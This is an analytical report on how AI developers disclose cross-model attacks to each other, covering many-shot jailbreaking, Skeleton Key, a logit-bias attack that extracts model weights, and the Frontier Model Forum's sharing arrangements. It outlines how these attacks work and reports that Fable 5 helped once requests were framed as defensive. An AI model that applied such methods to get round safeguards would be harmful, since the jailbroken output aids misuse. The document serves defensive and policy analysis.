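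The briefing was a meeting that covered possible fixes as well as the attack, and it apparently came early. That compares well with Meltdown and Spectre, where the chipmakers took about five months to start sharing fixes. Including academics is more unusual, because CERT/CC normally starts with those who can write a fix, and academics can't change a product like ChatGPT. But Anthropic had no complete fix to offer and wanted help finding one.

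Anthropic has never disclosed which companies attended the meeting, when it took place, how much notice it gave before publication, or what the companies did with the information. It also hasn't said whether they agreed to an embargo or had any say in the publication date. The tested version of GPT-4 came out in November 2023, so some of the experiments took place within five months of publication, but the meeting may have come before or after them.

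These gaps make it impossible to check the briefing for the faults that spoiled the software embargoes. With Heartbleed, reporters and researchers could reconstruct who knew on which day, and the order was hard to defend. Nobody outside can tell whether Anthropic's list favoured large companies over small ones, or whether it included Google, whose models Anthropic hadn't included in the comparison. Nor can anyone tell whether the notice helped. Anthropic, which found the attack, put some defences in place on its own systems before publishing but was still working on others, including for Claude 3, its newest models at the time. Its rivals probably hadn't finished either.

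There may be good reasons to withhold some of these details. A list of recipients would have identified companies with a known weakness, and a rival might skip the next meeting if it expected to read about its slow response afterwards. These reasons are much weaker for withholding the date of the meeting and the length of the notice, because disclosing them would not embarrass any rival, though it might embarrass Anthropic.

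### Skeleton Key, June 2024

Microsoft disclosed a different cross-model attack less than three months later, and it too told other developers first. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes an attack that takes several turns of conversation. The user persuades the model to add to its rules rather than drop them, so that it answers harmful requests with a warning instead of refusing. Once the model agrees, the user can ask for forbidden material directly.

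Microsoft tested the attack in April and May 2024 on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. The requests covered subjects including explosives, biological weapons and self-harm, and Microsoft reported that all the affected models complied fully. These results are broader evidence of danger across companies than Anthropic's questionnaire, but Microsoft gave no success rates or numbers of attempts. GPT-4 resisted the attack unless it came through an input that most products don't open to users.

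Microsoft said it had shared the Skeleton Key research with "the affected AI vendors" before publication. It also listed the models, so readers can work out who those vendors were, which they can't do for many-shot jailbreaking. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* dates the full report to 26 June, so vendors had less than three months' notice if Microsoft told them after testing began. Microsoft had also mentioned the attack briefly at Build, its developer conference, under the name Master Key, so the attack was partly public before the full report appeared. The vendors' response isn't public in this case either. The briefing over a model-stealing attack earlier that year left a much clearer record of a fix.

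Microsoft made none of the seven models, but it sells access to many companies' models through its Azure cloud service. This gives it a commercial reason to want those models fixed and lets it protect some of their users itself. Microsoft updated a filter called Prompt Shields to detect the attack, and the filter was on by default for models that Azure hosted as a service. Customers using Meta's Llama 3 that way therefore got some protection even if Meta did nothing, though people running downloaded copies did not. Briefing the big cloud companies can help protect users whom a model's developer can't reach, which is a reason to invite them even when none of their own models is at risk.

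### Anthropic's reasons for publishing

Anthropic gave four reasons for making many-shot jailbreaking public. It hoped that telling more researchers about the attack would lead to a faster fix. It had already shared the details privately and wanted others to share the attacks they found. It expected someone else to discover the attack soon, if they hadn't already. And it thought that the models of the time did not pose "truly catastrophic risks" but that future ones might, so this was the time to work on jailbreaks.

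The expectation that others would rediscover the attack is the best supported of these. Short versions of it were already in print, and context windows were getting a lot of attention. The paper also cites two other groups that were scaling up learning from many harmless examples at about the same time. Trying harmful examples was a fairly obvious idea, and someone in one of those groups could have thought of it during a long embargo.

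The hope for a faster fix is harder to assess, because publication also helped people working on attacks. *PANDAS*, a 2025 paper, presents a method that makes many-shot jailbreaking more effective by changing how the invented exchanges are written and chosen. Publishing stronger attacks also helps defenders by giving them tougher tests. But the companies at Anthropic's meeting had heard about the 2024 version, and a defence that recognised only that version might miss the improved one.

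Anthropic's wish for a culture of sharing is a good reason for the briefing but a weaker one for the post, since developers can share attacks with each other without telling everyone else. Announcing the briefing did at least show other companies that a competitor had done it.

### Would the argument about catastrophic risk hold in 2026?

The fourth reason is the most important because it addresses the objection that publishing a jailbreak helps people who want to cause harm. Microsoft describes a jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it will do. If the model can't do anything very dangerous, closing that gap can't cause a catastrophe.

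This judgement was reasonable for Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, but Anthropic gave little evidence for it. Its experiments measured how often a model complied, not whether the answers would have helped anyone carry out an attack. Anthropic was more cautious in the paper's discussion than in the post. It called the harms from jailbroken models significant and wrote that the benefits of disclosure "currently outweigh" the risk of wider use, partly because few organisations yet used such models in areas like defence and health care.

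The premise that a universal jailbreak would do no great harm doesn't hold for the leading models of 2026. By April of that year, Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview was finding software flaws faster than the software's owners were patching them. In 2025, OpenAI had spent months working with the UK government's testers to protect its models against biological misuse. A developer that takes such precautions can't also use that premise. The second half of the argument no longer applies either, because the future models Anthropic wanted to prepare for are now on sale.

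The models of the day were an imperfect guide to the risk of publishing, because the description of an attack stays public after those models are replaced, and Anthropic had found that this attack worked better on larger models. By publishing in 2024, Anthropic was in effect betting that defences would improve faster than models became dangerous.

Safety classifiers have made that look like a fairly good bet for models that a company runs on its own servers. Fine-tuning has to counter the power law within the same model that is learning from the examples. A classifier that checks the output avoids this problem, since instructions for a bomb look much the same whether they follow no examples or 256. Microsoft similarly says that malicious instructions to the main model don't influence a separate AI system that watches for abuse. Peng and colleagues showed later in 2024 how quickly a developer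 could retrain a classifier against new types of jailbreak. But testers were still finding universal jailbreaks in the most advanced models in 2026, so classifiers have made attacks harder without ending them. They also don't protect the copies of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B that people had already downloaded.

A developer that found a comparable attack in 2026 could still cite the risk of rediscovery and the need for outside help as reasons to publish, but it would have to weigh them against a much larger possible harm. Publishing in stages would probably be sensible. The developer could first disclose that the weakness exists and which defences work, then hold back the details of the attack until the companies it had briefed reported that their classifiers caught it. Anthropic may have asked its competitors for that kind of confirmation in 2024, but it has never said so.

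## The model-stealing attack, 2024: a briefing that led to a fix

In March 2024, the month before Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that a paying customer could copy a small part of some commercial models by sending them queries. The attacker learns about the model itself and doesn't need a forbidden answer, so this was a cross-model attack but not a jailbreak. The team told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google had both changed their products by the time the paper came out.

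The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities, so employees of two rival developers were on the same team.

### How a model's outputs reveal its size

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, a fixed grid of numbers, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA models held between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. Because the scores are computed from far fewer numbers, they can't all vary independently.

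Suppose a tiny model has a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a vocabulary of three tokens, which its last layer scores as *a*, *b* and *a + b*. An outsider can't see the hidden state or the layer, only the scores. Three prompts might give these:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt C | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Row C is twice row A plus row B, so it adds no new information. Every further prompt will also give a row that is some mixture of rows A and B. A table's rank is the number of independent rows in it. Here the rank is 2, the length of the hidden state.

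The outsider can also use the scores to learn most of what there is to know about the last layer. Rows A and B define the same plane as the real layer, but the outsider can't tell which coordinates the model uses on that plane. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is unavoidable for standard models. They use "recovering the layer" to mean recovering it up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

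Rounding errors in real models add tiny extra directions to the outputs, so the team looked for the point where additional directions became negligible. They tested six open models and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768. The attack found 757 because the model uses only that many directions at normal precision.

### What the attack recovered, and for how much

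No company the team knew of gave customers the full list of scores, but OpenAI and Google offered two features that together exposed it. One returned log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of its top few tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. An attacker could work out the scores for the whole vocabulary by adjusting the bias and watching how the probabilities changed. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

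The team attacked only models whose owner had agreed in advance, which meant five from OpenAI.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

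OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. According to the paper's text, the full attack also copied a layer from each of the five models, but the table of results marks the last three as not attempted, to keep their weights secure. For ada and babbage, the typical error in a copied weight was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for random numbers in the tests on open models. The team gave no results for Google's PaLM-2, though it considered that model vulnerable too.

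An attacker would have gained little, because the method can recover only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for that layer alone. The hidden size does give some indication of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google kept secret partly for competitive reasons. The bigger worry was that a later attack might extract more, since this was the first to extract any exact parameters from a deployed language model.

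### From notice to fix

The team's companion web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the dates. The researchers had the idea in 2020 but saw no real use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. They had a working version in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there. Google changed its interface after the 90-day disclosure period that is standard in software, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. If the 90 days are exact, the notices went out in the first few days of December.

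OpenAI gave permission for the tests, checked the results and asked the team not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. The team agreed, and deleted the data it had extracted. It did publish the sizes of the three older models, which OpenAI had since retired.

Google's own researchers had helped find the flaw, yet in the month of the warning Google was making the two risky features easier to use. On 11 December, it added log-probabilities and logit bias to its Python library for developers, according to the change list in NewReleases' *pypi google-cloud-aiplatform 1.38.0* (2023). The release may have been ready before the notice arrived.

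The two companies probably didn't need ninety days for the engineering. Both restricted an existing feature on their own servers around the deadline, which suggests that the deadline determined when they acted. They may have spent some of the time working out which customers the change would hurt.

Another group had found the same flaw. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) describe collecting nearly 6,000 full outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo between 1 and 19 February, while the embargo was still running. They estimated its hidden size at about 4,096, and guessed from this that it had around 7 billion parameters. Their raw measurement of the hidden size was 4,600 to 4,650, but they attributed the excess to corrupted outputs. They also published in March, so an estimate of the hidden size became public even though OpenAI had wanted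 the number withheld.

This rediscovery did no obvious damage, because the second group were university researchers and the secret was worth little to a criminal. Carlini and colleagues took it as evidence that malicious attackers could have found the flaw too.

### What the fix cost users, and what it left open

OpenAI kept both features, but the logit bias no longer changed the log-probabilities that OpenAI returned. A customer worked this out in a thread on its developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, and found that the bias still affected what the model wrote. The customer had been using the bias to get probabilities for only a chosen set of tokens, as one might when grading multiple-choice answers, and the same code had worked a month earlier. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March and noticed that OpenAI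 now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of five, which may have made up for some of the loss.

Google's customers had even less information, since Google Cloud's *Release notes archive* for its generative AI service lists no such change in February or March 2024. A vendor can tell customers that a feature is about to behave differently, even if it can't fully explain a security change while the flaw is still secret.

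Other fixes would have had bigger drawbacks. Carlini and colleagues considered removing logit bias, but developers use it to keep a model's output within a fixed format or vocabulary. Adding random noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would mean tracking every customer's queries, which raises privacy problems. Redesigning the last layer would remove the cause, but only in new models.

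Finlayson and colleagues thought the flaw could also help customers. Each model's outputs occupy their own region of the space of possible scores, so a customer could use that region as a signature to check whether a provider had quietly replaced or retrained a model. They saw no need for providers to change their interfaces. Restricting the features protected the companies' secrets but also made this check harder.

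The fix made the attack more expensive but still possible. An attacker with logit bias but no useful log-probabilities can still recover the scores by trial and error. Carlini and colleagues put the increase in cost at about tenfold. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, the price of mapping the outputs would rise from about $500 to about $16,000. The higher price would deter a curious student, but a rival company could still pay it.

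Researchers have kept finding smaller leaks:

- Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, showed that 20 log-probabilities from a single query reveal the number format in which a model computes its scores. Twenty is the number OpenAI began returning around the time of its fix.
- Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimated hidden sizes without using logit bias at all. Across 32 open models their average error was 23%, and they got four exactly right. For models with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million.
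- Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding errors in the way software applies a bias can give away information about the scores, even when the interface returns only text. They demonstrated this on three widely used programs for running open models.

Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers no longer let users bias the scores, though OpenAI still describes the setting on its help pages. The 2024 restrictions have therefore held up fairly well. On the most restricted interfaces, an outsider who once could get an exact answer for a few hundred dollars must now pay far more for a rough one.

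### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT's training data

Many of the same researchers had made a similar disclosure the year before. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages that ChatGPT had memorised from its training data. The attack made the model depart from its usual chat behaviour and reproduce training text about 150 times as often as before.

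One of the team noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers understood it only on 31 July, when they matched the output to a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. Other people had noticed the same behaviour in early August, before OpenAI knew about it, but hadn't realised the text was training data.

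Of the commercial models the team tried, the attack worked only on ChatGPT, so there was no rival to brief about it. But the team had also used older methods to extract memorised text from open models, and it sent early drafts to the makers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA. Because people had already downloaded copies of these models, the developers could at most train later models differently, for example by filtering out repeated or private text, and 90 days is a short time for that.

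A fix on one company's servers doesn't automatically reach a partner selling the same model, and OpenAI's patch left such a gap. ChatGPT refused when 404 Media tried to repeat the attack for *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But The Decoder, in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, could still trigger the behaviour in a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Microsoft sold through its Azure cloud.

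The model also still contained the memorised text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) described two attacks that recovered thousands of training passages from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

### Why 90 days suited an interface flaw

The model-stealing attack was unusually well suited to a fixed deadline. OpenAI could confirm the fault by comparing the stolen number with the real one, then rerun the attack after the change to see how much the attack cost. The leak came through an optional feature that each company controlled on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install a fix. Only providers that offered logit bias were exposed, so there were few companies to brief.

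The companies also had a selfish reason to act, because their own secrets were at risk. A jailbreak mostly endangers other people, so a developer warned about one has less to lose by responding slowly. OpenAI and Google's quick response is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a rival's warning about a jailbreak.

The 2023 attack met some of the same conditions. It affected one company's model, and OpenAI could block the kind of request that triggered it. But memorised text comes out in the model's ordinary answers, which a company can't turn off the way it can turn off a bias setting.

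In a later case, a flaw in learned behaviour affected several companies at once. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got four commercial models to reproduce text from copyrighted books. In their best runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered about 96% of the text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and said they would publish after 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice.

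On 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product by late November, but the researchers didn't say whether this was related to their report. These companies had as much time to respond as OpenAI and Google had in 2023 and 2024. Copyright lawsuits gave them a strong reason to use it, but there was no single setting they could change to fix the problem.

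## The Frontier Model Forum agreement: who is told and who is not

In the cases so far, whoever found an attack had to work out whom to tell. Since March 2025, six large AI developers have had a standing arrangement for warning each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The arrangement should make briefing a rival inside the group quicker and legally safer. But several important developers are outside it, and an attacker can use their models too.

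### From single briefings to a standing channel

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes earlier, one-off briefings about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's reports on threats it had detected. In each case, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other firms.

Many-shot jailbreaking may have been one of those jailbreaks, though the Forum doesn't name them. When Anthropic published that attack, the Forum's only members were its four founders. Amazon and Meta joined seven weeks later, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. A notice sent only to members would not have reached Meta or Mistral, whose models were both vulnerable in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic wrote of meeting "many" providers, so it probably told some companies outside the Forum too.

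The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers deciding what they could share, and all six had signed by the time it announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work.
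- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A cross-model jailbreak belongs in the first category if it could lead to serious harm. The agreement is meant for risks to national security and public safety, so the 2025 attack that extracted copyrighted books probably wouldn't qualify.

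Sharing is voluntary. The Forum's descriptions of the agreement don't mention an embargo, any rule about publication or a deadline for telling other members about a flaw. A member that finds an attack apparently still chooses when to tell the others and how long to wait before publishing.

### What a recipient may do with a warning

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of shared information. For example, members may use it to strengthen defences against known attacks, test their own models, or generate artificial training data to close known safety gaps. All nine uses must serve safety or security, so a company can train its classifier on a rival's jailbreak but can't use the jailbreak in a sales pitch.

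These limits ease two of the worries about briefing competitors. The sender has some assurance that rivals won't use the admission against it, and the lawyers can point to a purpose unrelated to prices or release dates. The Forum also says it has built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, though it gives few details. The limits will be hard to enforce, because the sender would probably never find out if a rival's product team learned something useful from a shared report.

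Warning a non-member isn't among the nine uses. If OpenAI shared an attack through the Forum and Amazon found that it also worked on a Mistral model, Amazon would probably need OpenAI's permission before telling Mistral. Members can presumably still warn anyone about flaws they found themselves.

More than a year after the signing, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, still saw legal obstacles. He told a US House subcommittee in June that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export-control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Giving certain technical information to a foreign company can count as an export, so export controls are a bigger obstacle to briefing a French or Chinese developer than an American one. Meserole also wanted agencies to clarify when they might have to make public information that companies give them voluntarily.

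### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant to prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body after a defined kind of event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

Suppose testers at one company find a universal jailbreak that also works on rivals' models. Telling the rivals is information sharing. If someone then uses the jailbreak to get help with a cyberattack, the company may have to report the incident to an authority. Blocking the attacker's account and updating the classifier are part of responding to the incident. The Forum wants to keep sharing separate from reporting because companies would share less if doing so exposed them to new reporting duties.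 It recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings, which would include most jailbreaks that testers find before anyone misuses them.

The distinction is sensible, but handling a cross-model attack under embargo takes some of the same organisation as incident response. The Forum expects the affected developer to lead the response, which works when there is only one. When five are affected, someone has to coordinate them, and the brief doesn't assign that job to anyone.

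### What the Forum has disclosed about results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Peng and colleagues showed that jailbreak repositories are useful for retraining classifiers. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which might come from an honest scientist or from someone planning an attack. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

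The Forum hasn't published how many flaws members shared, how quickly a warning reached the others, or what they fixed as a result. It also hasn't said how many of the six contributed, so one company may have supplied nearly everything. Outsiders also can't tell whether anything leaked. In its May brief, the Forum promised more updates over the coming months, but its publications list had no new progress report by September.

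The details of unfixed attacks should stay secret, but totals would be much less sensitive. The Forum could publish the number of warnings each year and the median time to a first fix without revealing which company was slow. CERT/CC gave the Senate a rough count of leaks from its own cases.

In November 2026 the Forum released something more concrete, a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the rating combines four scores:

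- how much capability the jailbreak adds
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

A shared rating could help members agree on which attacks need an urgent briefing. The score for ease of discovery also gives some indication of how long an embargo might last. The method is at an early stage, and the Forum has not yet established whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Developers outside the Forum don't receive the warnings, but they can use the ratings because the framework is public. Anyone can comment on it until 21 December.

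### The campaign against distillation

The best-documented use of the channel is against model copying. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and the companies call it adversarial when it breaks their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One source said US officials had estimated that such copying cost American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

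The companies were protecting their own interests, as with the model-stealing flaw, so this is weak evidence of how freely they share jailbreaks. Meserole also told Congress that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it if the copier releases it openly. This safety concern is reasonable, and it also suits the members' commercial interests.

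Using the channel this way makes it harder to invite Chinese developers to join. An analysis from China, Fudan University (2026), called distillation a widely accepted technique and described the Forum's effort as part of an escalating American campaign. A Chinese laboratory might well distrust a warning from a group that is also trying to detect its activities. The Forum's members are unlikely to want the companies they accuse of distillation to know how they detect it.

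### What a wider circle would change

In June, Meserole listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Significant developers outside the group include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, the French company Mistral, and leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Unless someone warns them separately, these developers learn of an attack when the public does, as many companies did with Heartbleed and Spectre.

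If the members admitted another developer, attackers would have fewer unprotected models to turn to, and the newcomer might warn the members of attacks in return. The members would also be helping a competitor and trusting it with their secrets. The newcomer would get time to prepare a fix and examples to train against, but would have to accept limits on how it used the information.

The balance is different for each outsider. SpaceXAI looks like the easiest to admit, because it is an American company and can update the service it runs for its customers. Mistral can update its own service but not its open-weight models, and export rules might also complicate admitting it. The Chinese laboratories present both problems, as well as the dispute over distillation. After Spectre, senators objected that Chinese customers had heard about the flaw before the US government, and they would probably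 object again if American companies sent jailbreaks to Chinese laboratories.

Some protection could reach outsiders indirectly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could add filters for the outsiders' models they host, as Microsoft did after Skeleton Key. A government tester could also pass on a warning. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to its models. The centre already tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it could check whether an attack on one company's model works on another's. But the companies would have to let it share what it learned from them, and the access agreements may not provide for that.

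### The case for a small group

The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will stop contributing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also thinks a small group can bring together the teams that build defences without sending them lots of reports they can't use. It calls its members the organisations "most directly engaged in building the technical solutions". This is a good reason to start with a small group, and the Forum describes sharing among its members as a first step.

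The other reason is the risk of leaks. If each company independently has a 2% chance of leaking a particular secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six companies and about 22% with twelve. A newcomer without established relationships might also be less reliable than the existing members.

How much those members would gain in return depends on which developers they leave out. If they brief SpaceXAI but not five other developers with weak safeguards, an attacker still has five alternatives. Each company they add raises the risk of a leak, but much of the benefit may come only once they have briefed the developers of every capable model. This favours a small group if the members think they will never reach everyone. But protecting even one more model helps, because attackers have limited patience and each refusal makes them more likely to give up or be caught.

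### How far safeguards differ

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows what an attacker can gain by switching models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, broke known jailbreaks down into their basic techniques, built software to recombine those techniques automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. The harmful requests covered several areas, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in one area, and estimated what it would cost to find one with its software.

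| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $58 for every area tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

$14,000 is about 240 times $58, so an attacker who fails against Claude can succeed against Grok for very little money. The figures are for an attacker with little skill, and expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found for some models about tenfold. The costs also depend on already having FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

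Grok's result supports the complaint that the Forum doesn't inform the developers whose safeguards are weak. But Gemini's safeguards were also weak, although Google helped found the Forum and had been party to the agreement for more than a year when FAR.AI published its results in July 2026. Membership evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Gemini 3.1 was already among the leading models at the start of the year, so its age may explain part of the gap, but Google was still offering it to the public.

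Early warning might not have helped either company much with these particular attacks. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known class, and other developers were already using defences. Anyone could find some of the techniques on public forums in about 15 minutes. The weaker developers mostly needed to adopt existing defences. A wider circle could still help if members shared working defences as well as attacks, and the February update suggests that they do share safety protocols. Google's result shows that a company also has to put such defences into practice.

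The leaderboard covers only four models, just one of them from outside the Forum, so it can't show whether outsiders' models are generally weaker. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has newer results that suggest members still differ from each other. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan published both results in November 2026. Success rates don't show whether Google has closed the gap in cost that FAR.AI found.

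Advance notice of a jailbreak may make little difference for a model that already answers many harmful requests, because its developer first needs stronger basic safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes testing models with 1,849 prompts that sought to misuse them for cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful response to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

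### Plans for wider sharing, and the Paris Call

The Forum announced in February 2026 that it would try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this, and it has not named any company that has joined. A pilot would let members check whether a newcomer keeps secrets and acts on warnings before they trust it with their most sensitive findings.

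Three members are planning a separate body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compared it to FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Setting standards is different from passing on warnings, but if the new body makes rules for handling jailbreaks, an even smaller group of companies will write them. Researchers outside the companies have proposed an independent clearinghouse instead.

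Governments took up the question on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, including between AI companies. However, they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover.

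The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies. By the next day, the Dutch government's list had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer included Sakana AI of Japan. The nine remaining companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

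The two groups of companies overlap only partly:

| Developer | Member of the Forum | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | No | No |

The declaration helps cross-developer briefings mainly because Mistral has now publicly committed to sharing alongside three of the Forum's members. Hugging Face's signature could also help, because many people download open-weight models from its site. But SpaceXAI, whose model did worst in FAR.AI's test, has neither joined the Forum nor signed the declaration. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thought the declaration was weak. It sets no deadline for an alert and doesn't define an early sign of serious harm, so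 each company can decide whether a universal jailbreak qualifies.

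## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Amazon told Anthropic and, within two days of the release, the US government. Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw the model before anyone had agreed how serious the flaw was.

Amazon's finding was about one company's safeguards, not a cross-model attack. But a developer that finds such an attack now has to consider that a warning may reach the government before anyone has time to fix the problem.

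### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models to find and repair software flaws. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safety classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything harmful.

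Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, to read the researchers' paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as defensive.

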